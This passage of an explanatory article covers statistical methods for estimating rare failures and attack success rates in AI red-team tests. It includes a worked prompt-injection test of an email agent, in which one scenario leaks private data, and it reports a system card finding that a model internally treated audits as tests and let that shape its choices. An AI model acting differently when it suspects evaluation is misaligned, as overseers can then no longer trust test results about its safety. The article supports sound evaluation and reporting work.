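| Extreme-value forecast | Each query's probability of causing a failure | Riskier queries continue the trend of the ten riskiest in the test |
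| Prediction over many attempts | Number of successes on each request | Success rates follow a Beta distribution |
| Importance sampling | How much the test over-represents each case | The test draws every important kind of failure often enough |
| Activation-based estimate | The model's internal state | A distribution fitted to ordinary states also describes the extreme ones |

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

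In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Their method has four steps.

1. Draw m queries from the same source as the future ones, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). This spreads out the small probabilities: one in a million becomes −2.6, one in 10,000 becomes −2.2, and 1% becomes −1.5.
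3. Rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 scores at least as high as the top one, and about one in 100 scores at least as high as the tenth. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores: ln(share of queries) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line. For n future queries, set the share to 1/n, which gives a score of ψ_n = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability, p_n = exp(−exp(−ψ_n)). (The paper's version has the sign of b reversed.)

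```python
import numpy as np

def forecast(p, n):    # p: elicitation probabilities of the tested queries
    top = np.sort(p)[::-1][:10]
    score = -np.log(-np.log(top))
    log_share = np.log(np.arange(1, 11) / len(p))
    a, b = np.polyfit(score, log_share, 1)
    return np.exp(-np.exp((np.log(n) + b) / a))
```

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under broad conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line at the high end. Jones and colleagues chose that family by analogy with the way language models improve during training, which they offer as an intuition rather than a proof.

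On such a line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p_n by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, and the forecast continues at that pace:

| Queries | Exponent (−log₁₀ p) | Elicitation probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
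| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

This line implies an average failure rate of about 1.3 in a million across all queries. Ten million requests with one response each would produce about 13 failures, compared with the 30,000 that the clean test could not rule out. But about nine in ten of those 13 failures would come from the riskiest 0.1% of queries, and a test of 1,000 queries includes only about one of these, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the extended part of the line.

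The line is uncertain because it is based on ten queries. Even if the tail has exactly the assumed shape, the slope has a standard error of roughly 45%. Changing the slope by one standard error, while keeping the value at 1,000 queries fixed, moves the forecast from 13 failures to about 8 or about 70.

A separate group of dangerous queries would cause a larger error in the estimate. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including none of them, so the line would look the same. Ten million requests would include about 200 of these queries and produce about 180 failures beyond those the line predicts.

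### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each. The team made forecasts for four Claude models from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, then compared each forecast with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The baseline was a normal curve fitted to all the scores in the sample, not only the top ten.

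In this table, a log error of 1 means that a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| | Ten highest scores | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest query: average log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Riskiest query: forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold: average log error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure: average log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method clearly beats the baseline and underestimates the risk less often, but its average error for the riskiest query is still a factor of about 50, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3,000. A developer with a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the method's average log error by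 0.68, compared with 0.08 for the baseline.

Most of these results concern the probability of one specific sentence, which a developer with access to the token probabilities can calculate without generating any responses. A model can give the same information in many other wordings, so the probability that it gives the information at all is higher. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team generated 100 to 500 responses per query and counted those containing a key term. The average log error was only 0.17, but this task was easier because the lowest nonzero rate observable in 500 responses is 0.2%, which greatly limited how wrong the forecasts could be.

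### Predicting success within many attempts

A persistent attacker can repeat one request thousands of times. The direct estimate of the within-k rate works only up to the number of attempts the tester made. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, extend it by assuming that the requests' success rates follow a Beta(α, β) distribution. This is the beta-binomial model used earlier for repeated runs. Averaging the chance of N failures in a row over that distribution gives

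within-N rate = 1 − [Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, the share of requests that still haven't succeeded shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). The tester can therefore start from the measured rate within n attempts and needs only an estimate of α:

within-N rate ≈ 1 − (1 − within-n rate) × (n/N)^α.

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 80%.

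The value of α can change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly alters letters had a lower success rate on the first attempt than one that uses machine-written suffixes, but a higher cumulative success rate by the 15th attempt.

Feng and colleagues predicted the within-1,000 rate from 100 attempts at each of 159 requests, for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that each request's observed success rate is its true rate, was off by 12.04 points because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed. The new method's error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request and 1.3 points with 200. Using 40 requests instead of 159 raised the error to 2.9 points.

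Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, the worst by six points (82.5% predicted, 88.6% true). All the true rates were between 72% and 100%, so the study doesn't show how the method performs on a well-defended system. If no attack succeeds in the test, the data can't determine α. The same judge scored the 100 attempts and the 1,000, so an accurate prediction may include the judge's accumulated false flags.

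The Beta assumption implies that every request eventually succeeds, given enough attempts. If a filter blocks some requests every time, the true rate levels off below 100% while the prediction keeps rising. Feng and colleagues give a version with an extra parameter for the share of impossible requests, but it is hard to tell from 100 failures whether a request is impossible or just very hard. Their confidence interval doesn't cover this uncertainty. It converts an interval for α into one for the within-N rate and treats the measured within-n rate as exact. In the example, an interval of 0.2 to 0.4 for α becomes 75% to 84% for the within-N rate.

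### Importance sampling

Instead of waiting for rare failures, a tester can deliberately make them common and then correct for having done so. Let f(x) be the probability of a case x in real use and g(x) its probability in the test. With s(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise,

true rate = Σ f(x) s(x) = Σ g(x) × [f(x)/g(x)] × s(x).

The tester draws n cases from g and averages the weighted failures:

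estimate = (1/n) × Σ s(x_i) × f(x_i)/g(x_i).

Suppose one request in 100,000 is of type A, half of type A requests cause a failure, and no other requests do. The true failure rate is 5 in a million, and 1,000 tests drawn from ordinary traffic would find no failures 99.5% of the time. If the tester instead makes half of the 1,000 tests type A and draws the rest from ordinary traffic, about 250 tests will find a failure. Type A requests are 50,000 times as common in this test as in real use, so each failure counts as 1/50,000, or 0.00002, of a failure. The estimated rate is 250 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or 5 in a million, with a 95% interval of about 4.5 to 5.5 in a million. Ordinary testing would need about 67 million tests to be as precise.

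If there is also a type B that the tester doesn't know about, which makes up one request in 10,000 and fails 20% of the time, the true rate rises to 25 in a million. Type B requests can appear only in the ordinary half of the test, which has a 99% chance of producing no type B failure. The estimate is then still about 5 in a million, with the same narrow interval. In the other 1% of tests, a type B failure with a weight of 2 pushes the estimate to about 2,000 in a million. The method is unbiased because these results average out to 25 in a million, yet nearly every test gives an estimate of about a fifth of the true rate.

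Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole responses. They sample from an unsafe version of the model, made by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often. Each harmful response is weighted by the probability that the original model would write that exact response, divided by the probability that the sampling model would. To keep the weights from varying too much, they can mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens.

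For most requests, 1,000 such responses gave about the same rate as 10,000 ordinary ones. The team reports savings of 10 to 20 times overall, and says it estimated rates around one in 10,000 from 500 responses. The comparison excludes requests that produced no harmful responses among the 10,000 ordinary ones, so it provides little evidence about much lower rates, though some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial systems rarely have.

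In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many responses in parallel from the original model instead of the unsafe one. They pause at intervals to copy the partial responses that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others. They adjust the responses' weights so that the total probability of each group stays the same, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if they choose poorly which responses to copy.

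For an event with a probability of about 12 in a million, one version of the method gave an average estimate of 13 in a million over 40 runs of 14,336 responses each. The average was close, but the estimates from individual runs had a standard deviation of 20 in a million, larger than the probability itself. By the paper's own measure, this version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

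The new method's advantage is clearer when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues collected samples for a narrow definition and reused them for a broader one, whose true rate was 289 in a million. Two methods that concentrate on the original kind of failure gave estimates of 113 and 121 in a million, because their samples contained too few of the newly included cases. The four versions of the new method gave estimates of 285 to 330. The two low estimates are an example of the type B problem in a real experiment, and a developer who revises a severity category could run into the same problem.

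### Estimates near one in a billion

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler event, chosen so that they could find its rate by brute force. They fed random text to three small models, with one, two and four layers, and asked how often a given token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They ran 4.3 billion inputs to get reference rates and picked tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method about 65,000 inputs, too few for most of these events to occur even once in ordinary sampling.

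Two of the methods use importance sampling on the inputs. One makes tokens that favor the event more common at each position separately, while the other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter. The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activations and don't need to find any input that causes the event. *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

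Wu and Hilton scored the results with a loss of r − ln r − 1, where r is the true rate divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7.

| Average loss | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell-shaped curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
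| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but the best score for the four-layer model is what a method would get if every estimate were about four times too low or 11 times too high. Even this score overstates how accurate the methods would be on a real system, because the researchers first adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the known rates, which a developer would not have. They made this adjustment because many raw estimates were zero, for which the loss is infinite.

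Parulekar and Liu (2026) removed that adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* by designing a loss that stays finite at zero. On the same models, importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events, because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they need not be.

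One method, a form of *multilevel splitting*, treats a rare event as a series of more likely ones. If a tenth of activations reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on for nine levels, the probability is 0.1^9, or one in a billion. At each level the method discards the activations that don't reach it, copies the rest and varies the copies slightly. The variation follows a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so the estimate will be wrong if the fit is wrong in the tail. Some of the extreme activations may also not correspond to any text a user could type.

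The best method depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, multilevel splitting performed best on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized heavily, QLD did better than splitting because most of its errors were overestimates. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

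The reference rates are also imprecise at probabilities this low. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs contain only about four cases, so the reference rate has a relative error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as estimates, not certified bounds. Neither study covers full responses, natural prompts or large models.

### Checking forecasts on held-out data

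An interval from any of these methods is valid only if the assumption about the tail is right, and that assumption can't be checked with the data used to fit the tail. The type B example had an interval of 4.5 to 5.5 around an answer that was wrong by a factor of five. Jones and colleagues give no intervals with their forecasts and list uncertainty estimates as future work.

A developer can test a forecasting method by withholding part of the data. For example, 42,000 queries can be split into 20 separate sets, each with 100 queries for making the forecast and 2,000 for checking it. If the method's 95% intervals are accurate, about one in 20 should miss. If the sets are also independent, four or more misses would happen only 1.6% of the time. Counting how many of the misses were forecasts that were too low also shows whether the method tends to make the system look safer than it is.

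The interval for the riskiest query has to allow for chance variation in the deployment as well as in the test. In the earlier example, the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries was 1.7%. Even if the developer knew the line exactly, the riskiest query would fall between about 0.6% and 12% in 95% of deployments, because each deployment draws different queries.

The hidden data also need to be new in the same way that future requests will be. Angell and colleagues wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, used a random 30% of the 7,725 results to forecast the riskiest of the rest, and found good agreement. Because the split was random, nearly every request had some rewordings in both parts, so the check covers new wordings of familiar requests but not new requests. New wordings are still a serious test, because on Llama 3.1 8B the most effective rewording of one request raised its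 estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%. To test for new requests, the developer should keep all rewordings of a request, and all prompts built on the same trick, on the same side of the split.

Held-out data can validate a forecast only up to the size of the held-out set. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the tests behind the forecasts, while going from 1,000 tests to ten million requests is a factor of 10,000. A developer who has checked a method up to 100,000 queries has some evidence for the forecast at that scale, but extrapolating from there to ten million still depends on the assumed shape of the tail. The bound of 30,000 failures doesn't depend on that shape, but it still requires that the tests be independent and that future requests resemble the tested ones.

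## Writing and checking the report

Suppose a company tests an AI agent that handles email and files for its staff. The testers devise 40 families of attack, each built on one trick, and write five scenarios for each family, for a total of 200. They run each scenario five times, which gives 1,000 attempts. Before starting, they write down what counts as a successful attack and define a severe failure as one that sends private data outside the company.

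An automated judge flags 14 attempts. People read all 14 and confirm nine as successes. They also read 100 of the 986 unflagged attempts, picked at random, and find no success among them. These are the scenarios with confirmed successes:

| Scenario | Family | Successes in 5 attempts | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 7 | 3 | Minor |
| 34 | 7 | 1 | Minor |
| 58 | 12 | 4 | Severe |
| 153 | 31 | 1 | Minor |

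The naive headline figure is 9 successes in 1,000 attempts, or 0.9%. An exact interval that treats the attempts as independent runs from 0.4% to 1.7%. But seven of the nine successes came from two scenarios, so the attempts aren't independent.

### From the log to the table

If the log has one row per attempt, a short program can count successes by scenario or by family:

```python
import pandas as pd
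from scipy.stats import binomtest

log = pd.read_csv("attempts.csv")
# columns: scenario, family, confirmed (0 or 1), severe (0 or 1)

def summary(unit, outcome):
    broken = log.groupby(unit)[outcome].max()
    k, n = int(broken.sum()), len(broken)
    ci = binomtest(k, n).proportion_ci(0.95, method="exact")
    return k, n, ci.low, ci.high

summary("scenario", "confirmed")   # 4 of 200, 0.0055 to 0.0504
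summary("family", "confirmed")     # 3 of 40,  0.0157 to 0.2039
summary("scenario", "severe")      # 1 of 200, 0.0001 to 0.0275
```

The main result counts each scenario as one trial, because an attacker can usually try more than once. The intervals are Clopper–Pearson intervals, which guarantee coverage when trials are independent. The interval for attempts uses the effective sample size because attempts within a family are related.

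| Result | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which an attack succeeded within five attempts | 4 of 200 | 2.0% | 0.5% to 5.0% |
| Scenarios with a severe failure | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 0.01% to 2.8% |
| Attack families with at least one success | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | 1.6% to 20.4% |
| Attempts that succeeded | 9 of 1,000 | 0.9% | about 0.2% to 2.8% |
| Successes found in the audit of unflagged attempts | 0 of 100 | – | up to 27 missed among 986 (one-sided) |

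The scenario intervals assume that scenarios in the same family are independent. Two of the four broken scenarios share a family, but that would happen by chance about 12% of the time, so it is weak evidence either way. The rate per scenario can't exceed the rate per family, so if the families are independent, 20.4% is a safe upper limit for the scenario rate, however closely scenarios within a family are related.

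The last row matters because the exact calculation allows 27 missed successes (the rule of three gives about 29), three times the number that people confirmed. If each were in a different scenario, attacks would have succeeded in 31 of the 200 scenarios, not four. Splitting the 5% allowance for error between missed successes and sampling gives an upper bound of about 25% on the true rate per scenario. Reading another 400 unflagged attempts and finding no successes would lower that bound to about 8%, so this company would make better use of its time by reading more attempts than by running more attacks.

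Real studies also make small audits that find no failures sound conclusive. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that flags patients whose medication may be unsafe. Clinicians checked 44 unflagged patients and found no missed problems, which the paper reports as a "100% negative predictive value". The one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of unflagged patients with a missed problem is 6.6%.

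The company should publish two sentences with its table:

> Attacks succeeded within five attempts in 4 of 200 scenarios (2.0%, 95% interval 0.5% to 5.0%). These four scenarios came from 3 of 40 attack families, and in one scenario the agent sent private data to an outsider. People confirmed every success counted here, but they audited only 100 of the 986 attempts that the judge did not flag, so up to 27 more successes may have gone unnoticed.

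It could instead have published this:

> In 1,000 adversarial tests, the agent resisted 99.1% of attacks. A random audit of 100 other results found no errors.

The second version is misleading, although its figures come from the same data. "1,000 tests" hides the repeated runs, the percentage hides the severe failure, and "no errors" makes it easy to overlook the 886 attempts that nobody read. A critic could mislead in the other direction by reporting that a data-theft attack "works 80% of the time". That is true of scenario 58, but the critic would have chosen the worst of 200 scenarios after seeing the results.

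### What to publish

Official guidance supports most of this but barely covers attack tests. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises discussions among government institutes from ten members, including the EU. The institutes agreed that uncertainty estimates are critical and that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, but they did not agree on how flexible a report template should be. The same group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also has a guide for outside testers, *Best Practice* (2026), which excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft with a section on analysing and reporting results, but the draft is for automated benchmarks.

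The network's guide advises testers to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. That isn't enough here, because a random 100 of the company's 1,000 attempts would include only about one of the nine known successes.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval of 74% to 89%. It describes the interval as the range of scores to expect if the evaluation were repeated with similar questions, which is a common misreading of confidence intervals.

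Kaur's template is the closest thing to a standard for attack tests that find no failures. It has 22 fields, and a developer fills it in once for each harm category and model. The list below is shorter and also works when some attacks succeed.

| Item | In the worked example |
|---|---|
| What one trial is, and how many attempts it allows | One scenario, five attempts |
| Exact count and total in that unit | 4 of 200 |
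| Number of scenarios with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 successes | 196, 2, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Groups of related scenarios, and how many had a success | 40 families, 3 |
| Severity classes, defined beforehand, with counts | 1 severe, 3 minor |
| Attempts flagged, confirmed and audited, and what the audit found | 14, 9 and 100; nothing found |
| Version of the system, settings and safeguards | The agent as staff use it |
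| Source of the attacks, and the rule for stopping | Written by the testers; fixed number of runs |
| Interval, with its method and confidence level | Clopper–Pearson, two-sided, 95% |
| Other tests and comparisons, including unpublished ones | None |
| Testers' ties to the developer | Company staff |

The definition of a trial and the distribution of successes matter most. From the six numbers in the third row, a reader can calculate the rate per attempt, the rate per scenario and the chance of success within any number of attempts up to five. The same numbers show how consistent the system is, which an average doesn't show. In tests of ability, NIST found that a set of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, but their answers to the same question varied more between runs on one task than on the other. The interval is less essential because readers can compute it from the counts, though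 they can't use the counts to work out what the judge missed.

None of these counts would help an attacker. ISED reasonably advises testers to withhold jailbreak methods and dangerous test questions from the public and share them only with developers or trusted institutions. A developer can keep every prompt secret and still publish the counts 196, 2, 0, 1, 1 and 0.

Other items are hard to supply, and Kaur is too optimistic in writing that the template needs only data a laboratory already holds. The developer has to give the attacks' success rates against both an unsafe system and an acceptable one, and the rate for the acceptable system is hard to measure. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for that rate, which gives a cautious estimate of how informative the test is. The developer also has to report how closely the test resembles each kind of input in real use. In the last field, the developer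 states whether the failure is probably too rare for any feasible test to rule out.

Developers also can't estimate the correlation between related trials if no attack succeeded. Even with some successes, Kaur would object to the interval for attempts in the worked example, because Clopper–Pearson assumes a whole number of independent trials and an effective sample size is usually a fraction. The Beta formula accepts fractions, but the result is then only approximate. Kaur prefers to publish the exact interval for the raw counts beside one from a model of the correlation. Two papers by government researchers describe such models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian framework for nested test data, and *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses mixed models, which estimate the difficulty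 of each question. NIST notes that mixed models can give narrower intervals but need more assumptions, which testers should disclose.

Tests of dangerous capabilities have their own checklists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists what developers should report about chemical and biological tests, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three model reports against it, partly to learn which recommendations are hard to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't ("SI" is the US administration's term for AI).

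### What developers have disclosed

Kaur reviewed nine documents published by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result included both the exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. It must be Claude 2's 4 flagged prompts out of 328, since Kaur quotes both numbers from one of the nine documents. None of the documents reported how related trials were correlated. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and the documents are now old.

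Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 does better, giving exact scenario counts for prompt injection, such as 13 of 40 in coding, beside the rate per attempt. The coding rate was 0.56% of 8,000 attempts, which must be 45 successes. The correlation between attempts in the same scenario is still uncertain. If the 45 successes were spread evenly over the 13 scenarios, the effective sample size would be about 3,300. If one scenario had 33 of them and the others had one each, it would be about 340.

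Disclosure in the newest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, looks uneven. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes exact counts from a biology exercise, in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. From these counts, a reader can calculate the exact interval, 54% to 96%, and see how imprecise the estimate is. Another result is given as a percentage of audit transcripts. In 43% of them, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the card's confusing wording and incomplete disclosure of these results. The number of transcripts also matters, because the rise could easily be chance with 100 independent transcripts per model but almost certainly isn't with 1,000.

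### Checking a rate published without its data

A reader who knows the number of trials can often recover the count. If a percentage r is rounded to the nearest 2h, the count k must satisfy

n × (r − h)/100 ≤ k ≤ n × (r + h)/100.

For one decimal place, h is 0.05, and at most one whole number normally fits when n is below 1,000. For whole percentages the limit is 100, and for two decimals it is 10,000. This function lists the possible counts:

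```python
def counts(percent, n, decimals):
    return [k for k in range(n + 1)
            if round(100 * k / n, decimals) == percent]

counts(1.5, 200, 1)      # [3]
counts(0.56, 8000, 2)    # [45]
counts(3.70, 1290, 2)    # []

[n for n in range(1, 100)
 if counts(78.6, n, 1) and counts(57.1, n, 1)]    # 14, 28, 42, ...
```

The Opus 5 browser test had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and its published attack success rate is 3.70%. No whole number of successes in 1,290 attempts gives that rate, since 47 would be 3.64% and 48 would be 3.72%. The figure may still be correct, because some attempts may not have counted or the rate may be a different kind of average, but readers shouldn't assume it is a simple share of 1,290.

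The last line recovers a missing denominator. VentureBeat reported that attackers using a graphical interface had broken through Claude Opus 4.6 by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Among denominators below 100, only multiples of 14 give both percentages. Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios, so the results were probably 11 of 14 and 8 of 14. The safeguards' apparent 21-point benefit would then come from three scenarios. Even if the safeguards protected those three and made no others vulnerable, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.25.

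Readers can also infer a minimum sample size from a single precise percentage. If OpenAI's figure of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol's resistance to hidden instructions is a simple proportion of trials, there were at least 174. With exactly 174 trials and five failures, the confidence interval for the failure rate would be 0.9% to 6.6%.

If a report gives a 95% interval but no sample size n, n is roughly p(1 − p) × (3.92/width)², where p is the reported rate and both p and the width are fractions. For ISED's interval of 74% to 89% around a rate of 83%, the formula gives 96, close to the true 100. The formula works badly for rates near 0% or 100%, and it estimates only the n that the developer used to calculate the interval, which may ignore clustering.

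For any published attack success rate, a reader can then work through these checks:

1. Find out what one trial was and how many attempts it allowed.
2. Recover the count and calculate an exact interval, using the number of separate scenarios as n if the report gives it and counting each scenario once.
3. If there were no successes, divide 3 by that n for an upper bound. Check that "0.0%" really means none, since two successes in 5,000 attempts also round to 0.0%.
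4. Look for the judge's error rates and any human checks, especially if the published rate is low.
5. Look for a count of severe failures. Without one, anything from none to all of the successes could be severe.
6. Compare the tested version, settings and safeguards with the system people actually use.
7. Find out how many attacks, categories and versions the developer tried, and whether it chose this result after seeing the others.
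8. If the rate comes from real use, multiply it by the amount of use, and check that the denominator counts only occasions when the failure could have happened.

A reader who applies the second check to the misleading summary of the company's test can work out the nine successes from "99.1% of 1,000", but not the four scenarios, the three families or the severe failure. The reader has to ask the company for those counts.
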